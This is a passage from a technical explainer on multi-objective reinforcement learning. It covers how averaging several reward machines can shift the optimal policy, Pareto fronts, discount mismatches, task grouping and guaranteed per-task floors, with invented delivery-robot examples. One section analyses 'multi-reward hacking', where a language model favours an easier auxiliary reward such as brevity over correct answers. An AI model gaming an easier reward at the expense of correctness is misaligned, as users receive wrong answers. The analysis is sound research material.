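The opposite rule appears in Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, a study of agents that train separately and then work as a team. Their composition ends only when every machine has finished, and pays 1 at that moment and nothing before. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its part, the probability that the team succeeds lies between

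max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) and min(V₁, …, V_N)

If three parts each succeed with probability 0.9, the team succeeds with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. For three parts at ½, the range is 0 to ½, which includes the success rates of both versions of the shared delivery plan (½ and ⅛).

If the run waits for every machine to finish, the agent gets no credit for partial progress, and the run needs another way to end, such as a time limit, in case one task becomes impossible. Stopping at the first terminal state makes sense when that state marks a failure that should end the whole run, such as a broken decoration in the office. When the state marks a completed task, it is safer to let the other machines continue, as in the robot's three deliveries.

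### The ButtonWorld experiments

Aronis and colleagues give each task three versions. The terminal version ends the run when the task is completed, the "once" version gives the reward once and lets the run continue, and the cyclic version resets and can give it again. They combine these versions in five ways.

Aronis and colleagues use Pareto Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one estimate of future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Pareto Q-learning instead keeps only the value vectors of plans that are Pareto-optimal among those found so far. The aim is to find the Pareto front, the set of value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. Because ButtonWorld is small, they could also compute the true front from a full model and compare the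 learned front with it.

They ran the learner with and without counterfactual experience. With it, the learner uses the events from each real step to compute the reward and next state that every joint state would have produced. Suppose the agent steps onto B in joint state (0, 0) and receives no reward. The same step from (2, 1) would have completed abb, so the learner can update the entry for (2, 1) too. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) shows that, for single-reward Q-learning, this procedure is ordinary Q-learning on the joint environment with several states updated in parallel, and that it converges under the same conditions.

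The environment must respond the same way whatever state the machines are in. Levina and colleagues point out that this condition fails when finishing a subtask changes the environment. For example, once the robot has collected a box, visiting the now-empty cell gives misleading evidence about what happens while the box is still there. ButtonWorld doesn't have this problem because its buttons never disappear.

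Each learner trained for 50,000 steps at γ = 0.99, with episodes cut off after 200 steps. Aronis and colleagues report averages over 30 random seeds, but in the appendix they describe the learning curves as covering five runs.

| Version of abb, version of baa | Joint states before and after removal | Optimal behaviour | Minutes per run, without and with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| terminal, terminal | 9, 5 | abb or baa | 0.5, 0.8 |
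| once, once | 16, 10 | abbaa or baabb | 0.6, 1.2 |
| terminal, cyclic | 9, 5 | some rounds of baa, then finish abb | 2.0, 4.3 |
| once, cyclic | 12, 8 | some rounds of baa, finish abb, resume baa | 1.0, 4.6 |
| cyclic, cyclic | 9, 5 | mixtures of the two, often alternating | 3.0, 7.5 |

When both tasks are terminal, there are two optimal policies, with values (0.914, 0) and (0, 0.914). Each completes one task and ignores the other. When both tasks use the "once" version, each optimal policy completes both, and the only trade-off is which task to complete first. Both learners found both optimal policies in each case, and they learned faster with counterfactual experience.

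In the cyclic versions, a stopping rule can greatly reduce the reward from one of the tasks. Repeating baa forever gives 0 for abb and 9.55 for baa. If the agent instead completes baa once and then finishes abb, and that ends the run, the values are 0.860 for abb and 0.914 for baa, a loss of about 8.6 on baa. If the run continues after abb, the value for baa is 9.38, a loss of only 0.17. An agent trained on the plain average would therefore never finish abb if doing so ended the run, but would finish it after one round of baa if the run continued.

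These trade-offs also require more memory than the joint state provides. After every round of baa, the agent is back on the same cell with both machines in the same states, so a policy that does exactly three rounds before switching to abb must also keep track of the number of rounds. The joint state is enough for a single weighted sum with fixed weights, but a deterministic policy may need additional history to reach other points on the front.

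In the terminal-cyclic experiment, both learners found the true front, and the one with counterfactual experience learned faster and more steadily. In the once-cyclic experiment, the plain learner missed most of the front. It found the policy that completes abb immediately, worth (0.914, 8.99), and its estimate for baa under that policy kept rising. Doing one round of baa first is worth (0.860, 9.38), about 0.39 more on baa. The estimates for such alternatives lagged, so the alternatives looked worse on both tasks and the learner discarded them. The learner with counterfactual experience updated the whole joint machine at every step and recovered the full front.

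When both tasks are cyclic, an agent can benefit from alternating between them. The sequence abbaabbaa… completes each task every 12 steps, whereas repeating one task completes it every 10 steps and never completes the other. The plain learner missed both extremes of the front and its exact centre, while the learner with counterfactual experience found the whole front. The comparison was less clear when Aronis and colleagues ran the policies. The plain learner finished with more distinct policies and a higher hypervolume (the area of value space that a set of policies dominates), but the learner with counterfactual experience had the higher average score across 50 weightings. Aronis and colleagues attribute this to the 200-step limit, which cut short policies learned for an endless run.

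The method has a clear advantage per step of experience, but it takes up to 4.6 times as much computing time. *Pareto Q-Learning with Reward Machines* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) also reports faster convergence than plain Pareto Q-learning on the joint environment. ButtonWorld has 25 cells, no randomness and reward machines the learner knows in advance, so it cannot show whether the method works with neural networks in place of tables.

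### Tasks with different discount rates

All the ButtonWorld tasks share one discount. Pitis (2023) proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that it is in general impossible to merge tasks with different discounts into one Markovian reward.

His example is an agent that chooses every day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

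The proof compares two future plans that begin with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans in each task's value just after that action. Just before it, the differences are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂, so with fixed weights the combined difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. With a single Markovian reward and discount γ, the combined difference would be γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). If the plans differ only on the second task, then D₁ = 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If they differ only on the first, γ must equal γ₁. A single discount can therefore satisfy both cases only if γ₁ = γ₂.

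The fixed weights follow from requiring that the combined preference obey the axioms of expected utility and be indifferent whenever every task is indifferent. Pitis also requires that preferences about tomorrow's choices be the same today as tomorrow, and that the method work for any set of tasks. Particular tasks that never conflict may still merge without trouble.

His remedy is to multiply each task's weight by that task's own discount after every step. On the first day play counts for 0.5 and work for 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day play counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, and work's weight keeps growing relative to play's from then on. The agent's state then needs one extra number per task. This number can take a new value at every step, so a finite reward machine cannot store it exactly. The designer has to keep it alongside the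 joint machine state or round it.

The remedy also makes the agent follow the first day's preferences on every later day. Pitis suggests a compromise, which is to reset the weights every N steps. In this example, that makes the agent play once every N days. Little is lost by the first day's preferences, since playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09, more than working forever.

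## Working out in advance what the averaged reward will favour

A designer can often work out before training which policy an averaged reward will select by listing the plans open to the agent, estimating each plan's value on each task, and comparing the averages. The calculation assumes perfect learning, meaning that the agent ends up with the policy that has the highest average. Any bad result is then a fault in the objective, which a better learning algorithm would not fix. The robot examples here and their figures are invented, and they don't use discounting.

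### A driving cost that every machine charges

Dividing every reward by N divides the value of every policy by N, so the best policy stays the same. If nothing else affects its reward, a robot that receives 1/3 for each parcel should deliver exactly as many parcels as one that receives 1. Dilution can change the best policy only if some part of the objective does not shrink by the same factor as the rewards.

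A shared cost can do this. Suppose each delivery takes 20 steps and earns 1, and every job's reward machine also charges 0.02 for each step the robot drives, to discourage detours. Parking is free. With a single machine, a delivery nets 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.6. With N machines, one of them pays for the parcel but all of them charge for the trip, so the average is

1/N − 0.4

Each delivery changes the averaged reward by +0.10 with two machines and by −0.07 with three, so with three machines the best policy is to stay parked for the whole shift.

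For three machines, the sum is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. The robot made one trip, but the objective subtracted the 0.4 penalty for it three times, once per machine. Each machine was sensible on its own, but the same penalty had been copied into all of them.

To repair this, the designer takes the charge out of the job machines, puts it in a separate term c and counts it once:

r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_N − c)/N

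| Number of machines | Net per delivery, every machine charging | Net per delivery, driving charged once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The repair fails if the designer averages the three payments first and then subtracts the driving cost in full, because a delivery again nets 1/3 − 0.4 and the robot parks. The cost has to be divided by three along with the payments. Any other term that stays at a fixed size outside the average, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, needs the same care.

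Sometimes it is right to count a penalty three times. If the robot's noise disturbs three customers, there are three disturbances to count, and parking may really be best.

The example also assumes that each machine keeps penalising the robot after its own parcel has arrived. If each machine stops then, delivering all three parcels averages +0.20, although delivering only one still averages −0.07. But with five machines, the robot is again better off parked, even under this rule.

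### Opposite rewards on the same step

Suppose a corridor runs past a hospital ward. One machine gives the robot a reward of 1 for using the corridor, because it is a short cut, and another gives −1, because the noise wakes patients. The averaged reward is 0. A corridor that neither machine rewards or penalises also has an averaged reward of 0, so the two corridors rank equally and a log of the averaged reward shows the same value for both.

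When two options tie, any small difference elsewhere in the objective decides between them. If the ward corridor saves one step, worth 0.02 in reward, the best policy uses it on every trip and wakes the patients each time.

An average reward of zero is correct if the short cut is worth one disturbance. The designer has to see the conflict before judging whether it is, so the training log should record each reward separately. The gap between the highest and lowest reward shows the conflict, since it is 2 in the ward corridor and 0 in the empty one. Opposite rewards can cancel in the same way in a language model's updates.

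### Three deliveries under the average

For the robot with three deliveries, each specialist plan averages 1/3 and the shared plan averages q, so the shared plan has the higher average exactly when q is above 1/3.

At q = 0.40 the shared plan has a higher average reward than any specialist, but it achieves only 40 per cent of each specialist's value, and each customer goes without a parcel on three shifts out of five. With N jobs the threshold is 1/N, so with ten jobs a shared plan that completes each job on 11 per cent of shifts would beat every specialist. Beating the specialists on average is therefore weak evidence that a shared plan is good. The average also does not reward balance in itself. A plan worth (1, 0.25, 0) averages about 0.42 and would beat the shared plan at q = 0.40, although one customer never gets a parcel.

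At q = 0.30 the three specialist plans tie for the highest average, as does every random mixture of them. A robot that picks one of the three at random before each shift is worth 1/3 on each job, so its average is 1/3, the same as for (1, 0, 0). The averaged reward is therefore the same whether the robot always serves one customer or serves each customer a third of the time. A learning algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will return one of the specialists.

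The even mixture also beats the shared plan at q = 0.30 on every job, so the shared plan is no longer Pareto-optimal if the robot may randomize. But the mixture never delivers more than one parcel on a shift, so only the shared plan can serve customers who need all three parcels on the same day. The shared plan delivers all three on 30 per cent of shifts if its deliveries succeed or fail together, and on 2.7 per cent if they are independent.

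### The reward that is easier to earn

The three jobs above are equally hard. When one task is easier than another, equal weights favour the easier one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* with a single choice between two actions. Their motivating case is a language model that gets a primary reward for a correct answer and an auxiliary reward for, say, a short one. Each reward is either 0 or 1.

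The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η. The primary-favouring action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the two rewards. If η is close to 1, one behaviour usually earns both. The probability ρ measures how easy the primary task is.

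The expected sum is 1 + η for the auxiliary-favouring action and 2η + (1 − η)ρ for the primary-favouring one. The difference is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Take η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. The sums are 1.10 and 1.01, so the auxiliary-favouring action wins by 0.09. Choosing it cuts the chance of a correct answer from 0.91 to 0.10.

A larger weight on the primary reward can reverse the choice, but it must exceed 1/ρ times the auxiliary weight. That is about 1.1 times when ρ is 0.9 and 5 times when ρ is 0.2. A model answers questions of many difficulties, and if the primary weight were fixed at twice the auxiliary weight, the best policy would give up the primary-favouring action on the harder questions, where ρ is below one half.

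The result covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives a lower reward for an extra success, and gives more for one success than for none. This includes the maximum but not the minimum, which gives nothing for a single success. Whether the auxiliary-favouring action is the wrong choice depends on what the designer wants. It is the right choice if a short answer is worth as much to them as a correct one.

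### What a weighted sum can select

In the two-garden example, no choice of weights selected the compromise of watering 40 per cent of each garden. How widely this problem applies depends on whether the agent may randomize and what it can remember.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). As with the gardens, no choice of weights makes the balanced action best, even though all three policies are Pareto-optimal if the agent must take the same action every time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show by example that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when only deterministic ones are allowed.

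An agent that remembers only its last action can do better than one that always chooses the balanced action. If it alternates between the first two actions, its values on the two tasks at γ = 0.9 are about 15.8 and 14.2, compared with 10 on each for the balanced action. Alternating is better on both tasks whenever γ is above 0.5. A reward machine with two states could store the last action.

Tossing a fair coin once to choose between the first two actions also works, with an expected value of 15 on each task. In general, if an agent draws one of several policies at random before a run, its expected value on each task is the weighted average of those policies' expected values. The set of achievable value vectors is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

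In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove that for discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions, this set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that deterministic policies achieve its corners. Their proof assumes that a run can start in any state. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the same for long-run average costs, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Every Pareto-optimal value lies on the boundary of the polytope and is optimal under some weights, so an agent that may randomize can in principle reach any of them.

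The remaining difficulty is that any weights that make a point in the middle of a flat face optimal also make the whole face optimal, including its corners. No weights can therefore single out the balanced point. For the delivery robot at q = 0.30, the face is the triangle whose corners are the three specialists. Equal weights make every point on it tie, while weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 make the first specialist the only optimum. At q = 0.40, the shared plan is itself a corner, and it is optimal as long as none of the three weights exceeds 0.40.

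For this reason, Qiu and colleagues describe weighted sums as hard to control, even when they cover every Pareto-optimal policy. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted gap between a task's value and a reference value. With equal weights and a reference of 1 for each job, it selects the even mixture at q = 0.30 and the shared plan at q = 0.40.

A designer can also map the whole Pareto front and choose from it. Luo and Pappas note that trying every possible weight is impractical and would not be enough to build the front. The method of Li, Ju and Shroff solves a single weighted sum to reach one corner and then moves from corner to corner. Neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in a single state, so at each corner the algorithm evaluates every policy that differs from the current one in one state. It keeps those that no other beats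 and works out which faces belong to the front. The algorithm runs one round for each corner of the front, and with 125 states and four actions it evaluates 375 policies per round. It needs a full model of the environment.

Neighbouring policies differ in one state, so the agent can reach a point on the edge between them by randomizing only in that state. The right probability depends on how often each policy visits it. Suppose one policy visits the state on 20 per cent of steps and its neighbour on 5 per cent, and the designer wants values halfway between theirs. By the formula of Luo and Pappas, the agent should follow the first policy on 80 per cent of its visits to the state, not 50 per cent. The first policy returns to the state every 5 steps on average and its neighbour every 20, so this choice divides the time equally between them.

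*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) concludes that, if the agent may randomize, it is enough to find one best policy for each setting of the weights, because mixtures of those policies can satisfy any rule that never ranks a policy lower for doing better on a task.

Sometimes randomizing is unacceptable. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss. In such cases, the designer needs deterministic policies, some of which use memory, that a weighted sum may never select.

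The agent again needs memory when the designer applies a rule such as the minimum to each run's totals. Suppose an agent must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (5, 0), the second option brings both totals to 5, while the first leaves the lower total at 4. If it has collected (3, 3), the first option brings both totals to 7, while the second leaves the lower total at 3. The best choice depends on what the agent has earned so far, even though its current state is the same. Under a weighted sum, the earlier rewards would not affect the choice.

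### A source with larger numbers

Averaging also assumes that one unit of reward has the same value in every specification. Suppose the first customer's machine gives a reward of 2 for a parcel and the other two still give 1. The first specialist now averages 2/3, and the shared plan at q = 0.40 averages about 0.53. To maximise the average, the robot should now drop the other two customers. The shared plan would need q above ½ to win. Li, Ju and Shroff warn that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

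Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000), discusses a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes and that each resident can reward using a dial. If one resident habitually gives rewards twice as large as another's, summing them gives that resident twice the influence, which Shelton argues should not happen. Residents who know that they are training the system may also choose their rewards strategically.

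Rescaling every source to run from 0 to 1 removes the factor of two, but a source can still change the result by misreporting its ratings. Suppose two residents each rate their own favourite programme 1, the other's favourite 0 and a compromise 0.6. The compromise wins with a total of 1.2, against 1 for each favourite. If one resident instead rates the compromise 0.1, its total falls to 0.7 and it loses to both favourites, even though every rating is still between 0 and 1.

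Shelton's solution is to compare returns only within a source, never between sources, and to give each source an equal vote:

1. From experience with different policies, the algorithm estimates which policy each source prefers and in which situations the source cares most.
2. Each source has a total vote of 1 to spread over the situations the agent can meet. In each situation, it divides its vote among the actions.
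3. The agent's probability for an action is that action's share of the votes cast in the current situation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the votes until no source could gain by changing its own, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

He tested this on a track with two loops that meet in one central state. One source gives a reward when the agent goes round the left loop, and the other when it goes round the right. Once the agent is past a one-way door, it has to finish the loop. If the agent maximizes the sum of the rewards, circling either loop forever is optimal and it has no incentive to take the other one, which is the same tie between specialists as before. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies state by state is worse still, because in most states one policy goes left and the other right, so the agent moves back and forth near the centre.

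Under the voting method, most of each source's vote went to the central state, where the sources disagreed and the choice mattered. The agent picked a direction at random there and then went quickly round the loop. In a second test, with several delivery points, Shelton removed one source after training, and the policy adapted without further learning. Both environments were tiny. The method also models each source's preferences as closeness to a single ideal policy, so Shelton expects trouble when two very different policies suit a source equally well. Giving sources equal votes also ignores any real difference in their importance, so the method suits rival users better than costs in a common currency.

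### Scoring every specialist on every task

Nobody has a complete list of plans for a real environment, but a designer can get a partial one by training a specialist for each task and scoring every specialist on all the tasks. With N tasks, this takes N training runs and N² evaluations. The table below shows invented results for an office robot. To put the tasks on a common scale, a parked robot scores 0 on each task and that task's specialist scores 1.

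| Specialist for | Coffee | Mail | Mopping | Bins | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mail | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Mopping | −0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Bins | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.425 |

A high score away from the diagonal proves that two tasks are compatible to that extent. The coffee specialist scores 1.00 on coffee and 0.70 on mail, so at least one policy does both that well. A negative score means that the specialist leaves the other task worse off than a parked robot would. The mail specialist does this to the mopping, perhaps by driving over wet floors. The designer should check the scores in both directions, because harm can be one-way. The mopping specialist does not harm the mail.

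If the designer averages all four tasks, the bins specialist scores 0.425, and any shared policy with a lower mean will rank below it, no matter how even its scores are across the tasks. The specialists' means also give guaranteed bounds on the best average.

A low score is harder to interpret. The coffee specialist may neglect the bins because emptying them would delay the coffee, or only because its reward did not include emptying them. In the example of the robot with three deliveries, the specialists score 1 on their own jobs and 0 on the others whatever q is, so the table would be the same whether a shared plan completed each job on 30 per cent of shifts or 95 per cent. To find out how far two tasks conflict, the designer has to train one policy on both and compare its value on each with the specialist's.

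Judging by the table, the tasks here fall into two groups, coffee with mail and mopping with bins. The designer would train one policy for each group and run them at different times, for example one by day and the other by night. Like a task-conditioned policy, this works only if the robot receives a signal indicating which tasks are current.

### Estimating which tasks to train together

With many tasks, training a policy for every pair is expensive, and there are 2ᴺ possible groups. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, offer a cheaper estimate. They want to avoid negative transfer, which they define as the case in which training two tasks together gives a lower average reward than training each separately. Their method, PolicyGradEx, has five steps:

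1. Train one policy on all the tasks.
2. Run it on each task and record, for every action, whether the action did better or worse than expected, by how much, and how a small change in the network's parameters would alter its probability. A random projection shrinks each of these gradients from as many as millions of numbers to 400.
3. Draw random subsets of the tasks. For each one, use the stored gradients to estimate how well the policy would do after further training on that subset. This takes a logistic regression instead of a training run.
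4. Define the affinity of two tasks as the average estimate over all the subsets that contain both.
5. Divide the tasks into groups with high affinity inside each group, and train a separate policy for each group.

The estimate in step 3 treats the logarithm of each action's probability as a linear function of the parameters, which is accurate only near the starting policy. The error was about 2 per cent or less when the parameters had moved by up to 1 per cent, and as much as 10 per cent when they had moved by about 5 per cent. To check the groups, Zhang and colleagues compared them with groups based on full training runs, using an agreement score that equals 1 for identical groupings. PolicyGradEx scored 0.76 on robot-arm tasks and 0.73 on a simulated lunar lander, while random groups scored about 0.2. It used 21 to 26 times less computation than the full training runs.

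They then trained policies for ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark:

| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One standard policy for all ten tasks | 71.3% |
| One modular network for all ten tasks | 82.0% |
| Three random groups | 58.2% |
| Three groups with similar gradients | 69.6% |
| Three groups from PolicyGradEx | 94.0% |

The groups from PolicyGradEx used the modular network, so the fairest measure of what grouping added is the rise in success rate from 82.0 to 94.0 per cent. Using three networks instead of one does not explain this rise, because three random groups did much worse than a single network. The success rate was 89.5 per cent with two groups and 95.1 per cent with four.

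These results depend on how well a network learns as well as on the objective. Each arm task is solvable on its own, and the tasks differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, so a low affinity may mean only that one network has trouble learning both. The specialists' scores, by contrast, describe what finished policies achieve. Like the average, affinity pools the tasks in each subset into a single score, so a group in which one task does very well and another fails can score as high as a balanced group. After training the groups, the designer still has to check each task's success rate separately.

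## Securing a minimum for the average and for each task

A floor is a level of value that a policy provably reaches. The delivery robot that always serves the first customer has values (1, 0, 0), so its average is 1/3 even though two customers get nothing. A floor on the average therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum for any particular task.

Below, Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π on task i, πᵢ is the specialist for task i, Vᵢ* is its value on that task, and π̄ is the policy with the highest average value V̄. All N tasks share the same dynamics and discount. The first five bounds follow from short calculations with these definitions, not from published theorems. They apply to expected values, so a robot with a guaranteed minimum of 0.3 on a delivery can still fall below it on any given shift.

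### A floor under the average

Suppose no reward is ever negative. The policy π̄ does at least as well on average as any specialist j, and specialist j earns Vⱼ* on its own task and at least 0 on each of the others. So

V̄(π̄) ≥ V̄(πⱼ) = (V₁(πⱼ) + … + V_N(πⱼ))/N ≥ Vⱼ*/N

The bound is strongest for the specialist with the largest value, so the best average is at least 1/N of that value. For the three deliveries, this floor is 1/3. At q = 0.30 the best average exactly equals the floor, so no higher floor could hold in general.

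The bound fails in the example where all three machines penalize driving. A specialist earns a net 0.6 on its own job, so the formula gives a minimum average of 0.6/3 = 0.2, but the best possible average is 0, which the robot gets by staying parked. The last inequality fails because a delivery earns −0.4, not 0, on each of the other two machines.

A weaker version survives. If every reward is at least −m and every run lasts H steps, adding m to each reward makes them all non-negative and raises every policy's value by mH. Applying the bound to the shifted rewards and then undoing the shift gives

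V̄(π̄) ≥ Vⱼ*/N − (1 − 1/N)mH

With m = 0.02 and a run of 20 steps, the floor is 0.2 − 0.267, or about −0.067. This floor is correct but useless because a parked robot already gets 0. The designer can instead score any set of policies, including doing nothing, and the highest of their averages is a floor for V̄(π̄) whatever the signs of the rewards.

### How much one task can lose

The averaged reward can favour a policy that neglects task i, but only if the other tasks gain at least as much as task i loses. Because π̄ has the highest total value, its total is at least that of specialist i. Moving the terms for task i to one side gives

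Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π̄) ≤ Σₖ≠ᵢ [Vₖ(π̄) − Vₖ(πᵢ)] ≤ Σₖ≠ᵢ [Vₖ* − Vₖ(πᵢ)]

The second step holds because no policy does better on a task than that task's specialist. The shortfall on task i is therefore at most specialist i's total shortfall on the other tasks. This bound also holds when rewards are negative.

Suppose there are three tasks, and each specialist scores 1 on its own task and 0.9 on the other two. Each specialist then falls short by a total of 0.2, so the averaged policy scores at least 0.8 on every task. It could score 0.8 on one task, because a policy scoring (0.8, 1, 1) has the same total as a specialist scoring (1, 0.9, 0.9). Under full conflict, where each specialist scores 0 on the other two tasks, the bound on the shortfall is 2, which gives no protection because no task can lose more than 1.

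The bound also applies to smaller groups of tasks. In the invented table of specialists' scores, the coffee specialist scored 0.70 on mail and the mail specialist scored 0.60 on coffee. The best policy for the average of those two tasks alone must score at least 0.70 on coffee and 0.60 on mail.

In practice, training stops short of the optimum. If the trained policy's average across N tasks is ε below the best possible average, its total is Nε below, and the shortfall on a single task can grow by that whole amount. With three tasks and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum for each task falls from 0.8 to 0.77. With twenty tasks, the same ε lowers the minimum by 0.2.

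A specialist may score badly on other tasks only because its reward ignored them, and the bound is then needlessly pessimistic. Any other policy π can take the specialist's place in the calculation, which gives

Vᵢ(π̄) ≥ Vᵢ(π) − Σₖ≠ᵢ [Vₖ* − Vₖ(π)]

For the three deliveries, the specialists give no useful lower bound at any q. But if the shared plan completes each job with probability 0.9, using it as π shows that the averaged policy completes each job with probability at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

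### What a mean shortfall can hide

Sometimes only Δ, the mean of a policy's shortfalls over the N tasks, is known. Because no shortfall is negative, the shortfall on any one task is at most the total of all N shortfalls, NΔ. This bound holds for any policy, however it was trained, even if the tasks have different dynamics.

For example, the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on three groups of robot-arm tasks succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time, averaged over ten tasks. If every task is solvable, the mean shortfall is 6 points per task, or 60 points in total. All 60 points could come from one task, which would then succeed only 40 per cent of the time.

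The specialists also need to be well trained. A poorly trained specialist can score below the combined policy on its own task, and this negative shortfall offsets a real shortfall on another task. If every specialist is within η of the true best, the limit on any one task's shortfall becomes N(Δ + η). With ten tasks, Δ = 0.02 and η = 0.03, a task could still fall short by up to 0.5.

### Rewards that nearly agree

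Suppose the rewards are several scorers' readings of much the same quality, and at every step each one stays within ε of their average. Over a whole run, a policy's value on task i then differs from its average value by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). Using this once for the specialist and once for π̄ gives

Vᵢ* ≤ V̄(πᵢ) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V̄(π̄) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Vᵢ(π̄) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The shortfall is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2. If the rewards can reach 1 at every step, the largest possible value is 10, so the shortfall is at most 2 per cent of that maximum.

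The bound is loose for rare rewards. When the robot hands over the first parcel, that job's machine gives a reward of 1 and the average is 1/3, so ε is 2/3. At γ = 0.9 the bound is about 13.3, even though no delivery is worth more than 1. The calculation assumes that the largest difference recurs at every step, whereas the machines' rewards differ on only three steps of a shift.

The same factor of two appears in a result for language models. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare one model that writes a whole answer with a team of models that each write one segment. The team trains on the average of the segments' rewards, which may differ from the true reward for the whole answer by up to α. The theorem guarantees that the team can come within a chosen distance of the best true reward only if that distance exceeds 2α. The number of samples needed grows as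 the inverse square of the distance minus 2α. With α = 0.05, a distance of 0.2 takes about four times as many samples as it would with no mismatch, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a distance of 0.1.

### Drawing a specialist at random

A designer who already has all N specialists can get a floor under every task without further training. Before each episode, the agent draws one specialist with equal probability and follows it to the end. With non-negative rewards, its expected value on task i is

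(V_i(π₁) + … + V_i(π_N))/N ≥ Vᵢ*/N

because specialist i contributes Vᵢ* and the others contribute at least 0. Every task gets at least 1/N of its best possible value. For the robot at q = 0.30, no policy's three values add up to more than 1, so no method can give all three jobs more than 1/3.

Maximizing the averaged reward does not guarantee such a minimum. When the first customer's machine gives a reward of 2 for a parcel, the best policy for the average at q = 0.30 has values (2, 0, 0) on the three tasks, while drawing a specialist at random with equal probabilities gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.33). Guaranteeing the minimum this way lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.44. The probabilities can also be unequal, in which case a task whose specialist has probability pᵢ gets at least pᵢVᵢ*.

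This guaranteed minimum also fails when rewards are negative. If all three machines penalize driving, picking a specialist at random yields about −0.067 on each job instead of 0.2. The agent must also keep the same specialist for the whole episode, because if it picked again at every step, it could turn back before reaching any customer.

### Maximizing the worst task

The random draw uses only policies that were trained for other purposes. A more direct method is to search all policies for the one whose lowest value across the rewards is highest. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for a single policy that is evaluated on all the rewards at once and receives no task label.

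Park and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value on a task is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the task's reward for that action in that state. Finding the frequencies that maximize the lowest value across tasks is then a linear program, which a standard solver can handle if the transition probabilities and rewards are known. Using the lowest reward at each step instead would always give the agent 0 in a delivery shift, because at least one machine gives 0 at every step.

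Without that knowledge, an algorithm can use an equivalent problem over weights:

max over π of minₖ Vₖ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σₖ wₖVₖ(π)

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so the best weighted value under any weights is at least as high as the best worst-task value. By the theorem, the two are equal for some weights. In the delivery example, equal weights achieve this, and the best weighted value is 0.40 at q = 0.40 and 1/3 at q = 0.30.

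The search over weights needs the best policy for many weightings, but it may not need new data for each one. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) proves that one dataset can support a near-optimal policy for every weighting of m known rewards. The amount of data needed grows at most logarithmically with m. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action.

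Several policies can tie under the right weights, so finding those weights is not enough to find the right policy. Park and colleagues use the earlier example of three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The right weights are ½ and ½, but a learner that maximizes the weighted reward may always take the first action, which earns nothing on the second task, instead of mixing the first two evenly.

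To fix this, Park and colleagues add a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to the entropy of the policy's action probabilities times a coefficient α. This makes the best policy unique. It takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), which is about 0.38 at α = 1 and 0.498 at α = 0.1. A small bonus therefore gives almost the ideal even split between these two actions, but increasing it wastes more steps on the third. They report that their full algorithm, which doesn't need a model of the environment, reached higher worst-task values than the methods they compared it with.

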